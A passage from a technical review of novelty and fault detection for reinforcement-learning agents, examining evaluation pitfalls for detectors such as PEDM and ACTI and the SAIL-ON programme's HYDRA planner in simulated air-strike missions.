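Detection also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's main result for scaled movement, an AUROC of 0.927, is the same as its result at a severity of 0.8, which makes each movement 2.2 times as large. When movements were only 1.15 times as large, its AUROC fell to 0.608, and catching 95 per cent of the faulty steps would have meant flagging 70 per cent of normal ones.

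### Comparing the same moment of two flights

A detector can appear to work just because its score rises during every flight. Prediction errors, for example, may grow as the lander approaches the ground. Many tests treat the steps before a fault as normal and the later steps of the same episode as novel. In such a test, a detector that only counted steps would separate the two groups perfectly.

Starting the fault at a random moment, as Haider and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Let $x$ be the fraction of the episode that has passed. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, a step at $x$ comes after the start with probability $x$. Over many episodes, novel steps then have the density $2x$ and normal steps $2(1-x)$. The chance that a novel step comes later in its episode than a normal one is

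$$\int_0^1 2x\,(2x - x^2)\,dx = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

A clock would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83, which is better than many of the published results for real detectors.

Mittag and colleagues avoid this with matched-time comparison. They fly each test twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. They then compare the score at step 300 of the faulty flight with the score at step 300 of the normal one. A clock gives the same score for both flights, so its AUROC is 0.5.

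The Lyapunov detector mostly tracked elapsed time. Its AUROC was 0.901 when steps before each fault were compared with steps after it, but 0.539 in the matched comparison. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free flights as novel, it still scored 0.812. PEDM's AUROC fell less with matching, from 0.935 to 0.874. In the follow-up of 15 detectors in six environments, eight distinguished early steps from late ones even when there was no fault.

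Such an error can also make a change to a detector look more useful than it is. In a pilot study that used one agent and compared steps within each episode, giving a detector the agent's actions appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. The gain was 0.01 when the comparison used matched times and ten agents per environment.

Matched-time comparison also has limits. After a live fault, the two flights diverge. If the normal lander has landed by step 300 and the faulty one is still in the air, a detector may be reacting to this difference rather than to the fault. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences of a fault. The method works only for testing, because an operator has no fault-free copy of a real flight to compare with.

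### False alarms over a whole episode

Even hundred-step episodes often contain a false alarm at a rate of 1 per cent per step, and these flights are up to five times as long. If each normal step independently has a probability $p$ of raising one, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a detector has a false-alarm probability of $p = 0.01$ at each step, and steps are independent, a normal flight of $n = 500$ steps has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm and contains five on average. To limit false alarms to 1 per cent of flights, $p$ would have to be about 0.00002, or one step in 50,000. The detectors' 30 normal flights contained at most 15,000 steps, too few to measure such a rate directly.

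In practice, false alarms come in clusters. As a simple model, suppose scores move together in blocks, and each block has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold.

| Length of each block | Independent blocks in 500 steps | Flights with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 500 | 99.3% |
| 10 steps | 50 | 39.5% |
| 50 steps | 10 | 9.6% |
| Whole flight | 1 | 1.0% |

Flights average five flagged steps each in every row. With 50-step blocks, most flights have none and the others have about 52 each, so an operator who responds once to each cluster has to respond much less often than the per-step rate suggests.

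Clustering doesn't help if the errors belong to a phase that every flight includes, such as touchdown. ACTI, the detector that Mittag and colleagues introduced in the follow-up, reduces this problem by learning the normal average and spread of its score separately for each step. This shortened its detection delay by 16 steps compared with using a single average for the whole episode. However, it works only if step 300 of one episode resembles step 300 of another, so it doesn't suit a robot that runs continuously rather than in episodes.

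Correlation between scores also makes thresholds less certain. Twenty flights contain up to 10,000 steps, but if scores move together for 50 steps at a time, those steps amount to only 200 independent blocks. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of steps then depends on about two blocks.

Nasvytis and colleagues avoid the conversion from steps to episodes by limiting the share of normal episodes with a false alarm. The follow-up set this limit at 5 per cent for DEXTER+C. For the other detectors, including plain DEXTER, it allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of normal steps, or 25 steps in a 500-step flight. The average delay was 132 steps for DEXTER+C and 46 for DEXTER. Part of that difference comes from DEXTER+C's stricter limit on false alarms. Independent random alarms on 5 per cent of steps would produce an average delay of about 20 steps.

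### Why published rankings disagree

The papers that introduced PEDM, DEXTER, COTD, DEEDEE and ACTI each ranked its own detector first on most of its main tests. PEDM also came first in OOD-RL-Bench, which introduced no new detector.

| Paper | Highest-ranked detector | Main faults | Normal steps used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues, 2023 | PEDM | Severe physical changes | Before the fault |
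| Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024 | DEXTER | Correlated noise | Before the fault |
| Prashant and colleagues, 2025 | COTD | Changed physics, disturbed actions, rare states | Separate normal episodes |
| Aljaafari and colleagues, 2025 | DEEDEE | Correlated noise | Before the fault |
| Mittag and colleagues, July 2026 | PEDM | Nine faults in LunarLander | Same step of a normal flight |
| Mittag and colleagues, November 2026 | ACTI | Four faults in six environments | Same step of a normal episode |

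The choice of faults explains much of the disagreement. PEDM is better suited to sudden physical changes, while DEXTER and DEEDEE are better suited to correlated noise, which neither study by Mittag and colleagues includes. Three of the nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench scale the lander's movements, and PEDM led on all three. The follow-up study kept only the four faults whose severity the researchers could control in every environment, and none of these scales movements. On these four faults, time-series features scored 0.913 on LunarLander, compared with 0.885 for PEDM.

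A detector's ranking also depends on which methods it is compared with. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found that ensembles worked better than dropout and DropConnect. OOD-RL-Bench includes neither of those two methods, and its own ensemble method, which measures disagreement without checking the outcome, came fourth.

Some detectors may have scored well partly because they tracked elapsed time. On Pusher, DEXTER scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in nine of ten tests by Aljaafari and colleagues, and DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine. Their scores were almost the same for minor and severe changes. A detector that only measured elapsed time would score 0.83 if the changes began at uniformly random times. The similarity could be a coincidence, but comparing normal and changed steps from the same point in an episode would show whether the detectors respond to the faults.

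One of the comparisons also appears to contain an error. Aljaafari et al. and Nasvytis et al. each report ten results for DEXTER on physical changes to Reacher, and eight are identical. The other two, for changed body mass, are 0.71 and 0.73 in the earlier paper but 0.85 and 0.88 in the later one. The results for changed body mass on Pusher are also 0.85 and 0.88, so somebody may have copied them into the wrong place.

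Extra processing can also decide a ranking. ACTI averages its scores over 20 steps, and PEDM doesn't. At medium severity, averaging raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, about the same as its overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM. Averaging PEDM's scores too might therefore close much of the gap. ACTI's central idea was to compare forward and backward predictions of each transition, but a version that predicted only forwards had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. The paper recommends the simpler version.

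The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking of detectors by speed. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's threshold was the highest normal score, while most of the other detectors used a percentile. PEDM was the slowest of the eight, and time-series features were the fastest, with an average delay of 49 steps. In the follow-up, both used the 95th percentile as the threshold, and PEDM was faster, at 12.5 steps compared with 39 for time-series features. The faults and environments also differed, but PEDM's poor result in OOD-RL-Bench probably had more to do with its threshold than with its predictions.

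The papers disagree on what a detector should find. Prashant and colleagues also want alarms for unfamiliar states under unchanged rules, which a detector of changed transitions can't identify. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue from a safety standpoint that a monitor shouldn't intervene after a slight change if the agent can still do its task. They found it difficult to distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones in their experiments, and the usual tests could be misleading depending on the definition of "unknown". OOD-RL-Bench labels every step after a fault begins as anomalous, even if the lander still lands safely.

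### One environment and one policy

Mittag and colleagues present the LunarLander results as a demonstration of the benchmark, not a general ranking of detectors. All the flights used the same trained agent. Another agent might fire the main engine more often, giving a detector more chances to catch a fault that depends on that engine. More flights by the same agent wouldn't reveal such differences.

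In the follow-up, detector performance depended heavily on the environment. Time-series features had been ahead on LunarLander with the same four types of fault, but on Acrobot their AUROC was 0.698, compared with 0.904 for PEDM. For action-dependent dynamics, ACTI scored 0.894 and PEDM 0.600 on a simplified version of Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot. A version of ACTI without access to the agent's actions did just as well on Breakout, with 0.897, even though the fault was meant to test the value of knowing them.

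Even the larger study has gaps. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed the researchers' checks, often because a higher severity setting didn't reliably produce a larger effect. The researchers therefore tested action-dependent dynamics, like delayed readings, in only two environments. All six environments were simulated, and every fault began at a fixed time. The benchmark's code and faults are public, so developers could tune future detectors to them. Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on kinds of fault that the developers haven't seen.

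## An air-strike simulation with unannounced changes

A US military research programme had already made unannounced changes central to its tests. DARPA (2019) announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) because AI systems cope badly with conditions that troops commonly face, such as an adversary's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain. The programme ran until 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built agents while six others designed the changes and ran the tests. The testers kept the changes secret so that the agents' designers couldn't anticipate them. Each agent also had to work in several settings, such as Minecraft, Monopoly and Angry Birds, and by the end of the programme in a military simulation.

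### Eight types of military novelty

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, applied the programme's list of novelty types to a simple mission called Scenario Zero. An AI agent flies a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles keep their usual range. When the range increases, the launchers destroy the jet. The agent doesn't detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the launchers also destroy.

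| Type | Example in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town lies near the target |
| Agents | A launcher's missiles fly further |
| Actions | A launcher becomes mobile |
| Relations | A sensor breaks and sends the jet no data |
| Interactions | A sensor sends the jet false data |
| Rules | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| Goals | A launcher hunts the jet instead of guarding the store |
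| Events | An enemy fighter appears in the middle of the mission |

The types describe which part of the scenario changes, not how the change reaches the agent. For example, the broken sensor is an observation novelty, but it shares a category with a launcher moved to more difficult terrain. Papers also classify the same change differently. Chadwick and colleagues list a harder-to-destroy launcher under "interactions", while a later study with some of the same authors lists it under "relations". The programme revised the list several times, and "rules" eventually became "environment".

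A change also has to be large enough to matter. If the maximum missile range in an agent's model is 50 kilometres and a missile flies 51, this is technically a novelty but probably won't affect the mission. Researchers call this a nuisance novelty. To produce changes of different sizes, Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the new range from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 50, 55 or 60 kilometres for easy, medium and hard versions.

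### HYDRA, a planner with a hand-written model

Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024), tested an agent called HYDRA on a larger mission. Two aircraft must destroy an enemy radar station and return without being hit by surface-to-air missiles. A surveillance drone reports the enemy's positions at the start. A campaign consists of 20 of these missions in a row, called battles. At a random battle, the simulator makes an unannounced change to one feature of the scenario, which lasts for the rest of the campaign.

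HYDRA uses a planning program that searches a model of the mission for a sequence of actions that should achieve the goal. Its designers wrote the model by hand in PDDL+, a language for describing what actions do, which events follow automatically, and how quantities such as an aircraft's position change over time. HYDRA is not a reinforcement learner and has no trained policy, so the results don't show how a trained combat agent would have coped with the same changes.

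The method of detection does carry over. HYDRA compares its model's predictions with what happened, as PEDM and the world-model detectors do, although it checks the outcome of a whole plan rather than a single step. The experimental design also carries over, because it measures performance before the change, detection of the change, and performance afterwards in the same campaign. The repair is harder to transfer, because it edits explicit numbers, such as the missile range, that a neural policy doesn't contain.

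Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, measured the advantage of an editable model on a three-dimensional version of CartPole. They made the cart ten times heavier after seven episodes. A DQN agent's reward fell to about 20 per cent of the maximum, and HYDRA's fell to about 40 per cent. HYDRA then recovered almost fully in as few as six episodes, while a DQN that continued to learn had reached only about 40 per cent after 300. In one repair, HYDRA changed the cart's mass in its model from 1 to 10, which matched the actual change.

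This comparison favours HYDRA because its designers had given it the physics of the task and included the cart's mass among the numbers it could adjust. Even with that help, recovery can be slower. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues found that it took around 20 episodes in an earlier CartPole experiment with other changes (*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, 2023).

### The inconsistency score

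HYDRA's novelty score measures how far events departed from the plan. In the original version, $o_i$ is the observed state at step $i$, $e_i$ is the state the model predicted, and $n$ is the number of steps:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i\,\lVert o_i - e_i\rVert.$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because small errors in sensing and rounding build up over time. If the distances at three successive steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the score is $(0 + 0.09 + 0.162)/3 = 0.084$. In CartPole, the designers set the threshold at 0.009, so this score would trigger a repair. In Angry Birds, where the model is much less accurate and the score has a different formula, they set it at 10.

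Chao and colleagues could not compare the air missions with their predictions step by step. The aircraft act at the same time, and an action may start later than planned, so intermediate predicted states have no exact counterparts in the simulator. The team therefore compares only the end of the battle with the predicted end. The comparison covers the condition of the aircraft, enemy units and any neutral sites, the aircraft's positions, and any report that the strike destroyed a protected site. Differences are weighted by importance, so an unexpectedly lost aircraft adds 10 to the score, far more than a small error in a target's remaining strength.

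### Finding a longer missile range

Suppose the enemy's missiles can now reach three cells of the map grid instead of two. HYDRA's model still contains the old range, so the planner picks a route that would be safe at that range. The missiles destroy the aircraft, and the radar station survives. In the simpler of the two simulators, the inconsistency score for this change was 20, which matches the loss of both aircraft.

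HYDRA then searches for a change to the model that would have predicted this result. It alters one number by a fixed amount, simulates the old plan again in the altered model, and recalculates the score. A simplified version of the search looks like this:

| Change to the model | Predicted result of the old plan | Fits what happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | Aircraft return, target destroyed | No |
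| Target withstands one more hit | Aircraft return, target survives | Partly |
| Missile range one cell longer | Aircraft lost, target survives | Yes |
| Missile range two cells longer | Aircraft lost, target survives | Yes, but with a larger change |

When several changes explain the result equally well, HYDRA picks the smallest. In the experiment, adding one cell to the range cut the score by 95 per cent, to 1, and the search took 74 seconds. The planner then found a new route around the launcher that let the aircraft fire and return home. After the next battle, the score was 0.

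The smallest explanation isn't always correct. If the range had grown by two cells, HYDRA would still have added only one after the same losses. Its new route could then pass within the actual range, and HYDRA would detect the error only by losing more aircraft.

### Detection without recovery

The more realistic simulator, which Chao and colleagues call high-fidelity, includes a lot of randomness. A missile may miss an aircraft it should have hit, and a target may withstand more missiles than the aircraft carry. The table shows HYDRA's results in this simulator for the four types of change tested.

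| Change | Detected | False positives | Targets destroyed before | Targets destroyed after | Aircraft surviving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target (object) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Longer missile range (agent) | 100% | 22% | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| Target harder to destroy (relation) | 100% | 17% | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather (environment) | 94% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

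The baseline agent destroyed every target before the change and none afterwards. It also detected no changes, but only because it had no detector.

The 5 per cent in the first row is a success. Chao and colleagues designed HYDRA to abandon the mission if a protected site, such as a civilian building, is too close to the target. After the change, the baseline destroyed the protected site in every battle, while HYDRA destroyed it in 5 per cent. However, HYDRA didn't have to work out that something had changed, because a news report after the battle revealed that the strike had hit a protected site. It had to identify which target the site was near.

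The longer missile range shows most clearly that detecting a change does not ensure recovery from it. HYDRA detected this change every time but destroyed only 9 per cent of its targets afterwards, although 64 per cent of its aircraft survived, compared with none of the baseline's. It recovered much more of its original performance with the tougher target and the severe weather.

These percentages probably come from very few battles. For the missile range, 78 and 22 per cent are 7 and 2 of 9 battles before the change, and 9 and 64 per cent are 1 and 7 of 11 after it, which adds up to one campaign of 20 battles. The other three rows also fit a single campaign each, with the change after 1, 6 and 3 battles. If so, the false positive rate of 22 per cent is two false alarms in nine battles, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent.

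### False alarms before the change

In both rows with false alarms, the false positive rate and the share of targets destroyed before the change add up to 100 per cent. The simplest explanation is that HYDRA raised an alarm whenever a mission failed by chance. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA's model doesn't yet account for all the ordinary randomness in the high-fidelity simulator.

It is less clear why HYDRA did worse than the baseline before anything had changed. The paper describes the baseline in one place as the simulators' own planners and in another as HYDRA without detection and repair. If the second description is correct, both agents started with the same model and should have done equally well until HYDRA's first false alarm. HYDRA may then have changed a correct model and planned worse missions as a result. With so few battles, chance could also explain the difference.

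In Angry Birds, Mohan and colleagues had HYDRA adapt only after a score stayed above its threshold for more than three episodes in a row, unless it detected an unknown object. In the air missions, one inconsistent battle is enough to trigger adaptation. A longer wait would filter out more chance failures, but each additional battle could mean losing two aircraft.

SAIL-ON's own measures are stricter about false alarms. Under the main detection measure, a campaign counts as correctly detected only if the agent's first alarm comes after the change. If each row of the table is a single campaign, the missile-range and tougher-target campaigns would both fail this test, despite their listed detection rates of 100 per cent.

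The programme's measures of recovery can also give very different impressions of the same result. One divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it. Another compares the two agents after the change:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{P_{\text{agent}}}{P_{\text{agent}} + P_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

When performance is measured by targets destroyed after the missile range increased, HYDRA scores 0.09 on the first measure. On the second, it scores $0.09/(0.09 + 0) = 1$, the highest possible score, but any success would have produced the same score because the baseline destroyed nothing.

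### Results in the simpler simulator

The medium-fidelity simulator has much less compounding randomness. HYDRA detected every type of change there, raised no false alarms and destroyed every target before the change was introduced. The table shows the results after the change, including two types of change that the high-fidelity results don't cover.

| Change | Targets destroyed | Aircraft surviving | Repairs needed | Search time |
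|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target (object) | 5% | 100% | 1 | 31 s |
| Longer missile range (agent) | 100% | 50% | 1 | 74 s |
| Target harder to destroy (relation) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 7 s |
| Severe weather (environment) | 85% | 100% | 3 | 51 s |
| Enemy aircraft patrol a new area (goal) | 100% | 50% | 1 | 31 s |
| Advanced enemy aircraft appear (event) | 100% | 50% | 1 | 31 s |

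When the missile range was increased, HYDRA destroyed 100 per cent of targets in this simulator and 9 per cent in the high-fidelity one. The repair method was the same in both, so its success depends heavily on how well the hand-written model initially matches the simulator. A real battlefield would presumably be harder to model than either simulator.

Even after the repair, the aircraft sometimes entered the missiles' range, where their survival depended on chance. Half the time both escaped, and half the time the missiles destroyed one and the other hit the target. HYDRA's model is deterministic, so it always predicts the same result for a given plan. No value for the missile range can therefore explain why the same route is safe in one run and leads to the loss of an aircraft in another. The score stayed at 10 after each such loss, and further repairs couldn't reduce it.

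HYDRA needed three repairs to account for the severe weather because it could detect that something had stopped the aircraft, but not where along the route. Each repair placed a storm in one cell of the map. If the next mission also failed, HYDRA tried a different cell. Chao and colleagues had it record its guesses so that it wouldn't repeat them. In this campaign the storm was only three cells from the start, and one farther away could have taken more missions to find.

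### Wrong explanations that worked

HYDRA misdiagnosed the last two changes in the table. Enemy aircraft had destroyed HYDRA's aircraft, but it attributed the losses to ground missiles and raised its estimate of their range by one cell. The planner then chose a route further from the launcher, which also avoided the enemy aircraft because they happened to be in the same area.

HYDRA could not have found the right explanation, because the features it could adjust did not include enemy aircraft. Trying every possible change to the model would take too long, so Chao and colleagues chose the features by hand: storm zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, the range of each enemy's missiles and how much damage each enemy could withstand.

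It did have an entry for each of the other four changes in the experiment. Four of the paper's authors had also helped write the military list of novelty types, so HYDRA's designers knew what kinds of change to expect, even though the system was not given the changes in advance. The results show that HYDRA can identify which of several anticipated features has changed, and by how much. They provide much less evidence about how it handles a change that nobody anticipated, which was the problem SAIL-ON set out to study. The experiment also left out two of the eight novelty types, actions and interactions.

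A wrong explanation can be good enough if it leads to the right action, but it may fail when conditions change again. If the enemy aircraft moved to the other side of the map, HYDRA would keep avoiding a harmless area around the launcher and could fly straight into the aircraft. The scoring for Scenario Zero wouldn't reveal the mistake, because destroying the target without losses earns full marks and counts as evidence that the agent characterised the novelty correctly.

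### Alarms after the battle

PEDM sometimes needed only a few steps to raise an alarm, but HYDRA compares only final outcomes, so it can't detect a change until at least one full mission has ended. By then, the longer-range missiles have destroyed the first aircraft. That loss is acceptable in a simulator, or when an operator can send cheap drones first, but not when the first mission has a crew on board.

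The search took between 7 and 74 seconds on an ordinary computer, so there might be time to revise the plan on a long flight. But there is no score that works before the outcome is known. Chao and colleagues plan to make HYDRA adapt during a mission, but they would have to solve the problem of matching predicted states to observed ones, which had led them to compare only the final states.

Checking several signals could help. In Angry Birds, Mohan and colleagues also gave HYDRA a monitor for unknown objects and a neural network that predicted the reward of each shot. The error in predicted reward had an AUROC of 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, and 0.86 when a magician turned objects into pigs. But for five of the nine changes, including a storm that pushed the birds, the AUROC was only between 0.53 and 0.55.

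### Later evaluations and successors

SAIL-ON carried out three major evaluations, each with more types of novelty and more settings. For Monopoly, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 changes. An agent played repeated tournaments and had to send a signal once it was confident something had changed. The testers measured how quickly the agent signaled and, separately, how much its share of wins changed.

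Some detectors did very well in such hidden tests. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for a version of CartPole with added moving balls. A separate team changed the number of balls, how they moved or whether they attacked the cart, and the detector found nearly all the changes that affected performance.

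Across the programme, though, Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance after a change doesn't directly depend on detecting it accurately. Some agents kept working because their method didn't rely on what had changed. For example, when Mohan and colleagues roughly doubled gravity in CartPole, HYDRA's performance hardly fell, and it made no repairs. Holder and colleagues also found that identifying the type of novelty didn't significantly help agents adapt, which fits with HYDRA's success despite misdiagnoses. They add that other researchers have difficulty verifying the results because of the secrecy that makes these tests valuable.

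Two studies continue this work outside military simulation. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) tested a system that recognises species and activities and can ask for feedback when it detects something new. Its detection was excellent in most trials, but it raised a false alarm in a trial without novelty. It still struggled to outperform a version of itself that ignored novelty. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) examines agents that work at a computer's command line. It pairs each task with an altered version, in which a tool may be missing or file permissions may have changed. It compares successful attempts at both versions to check whether the change made the agents work differently, for instance by inspecting other files or avoiding the missing tool.
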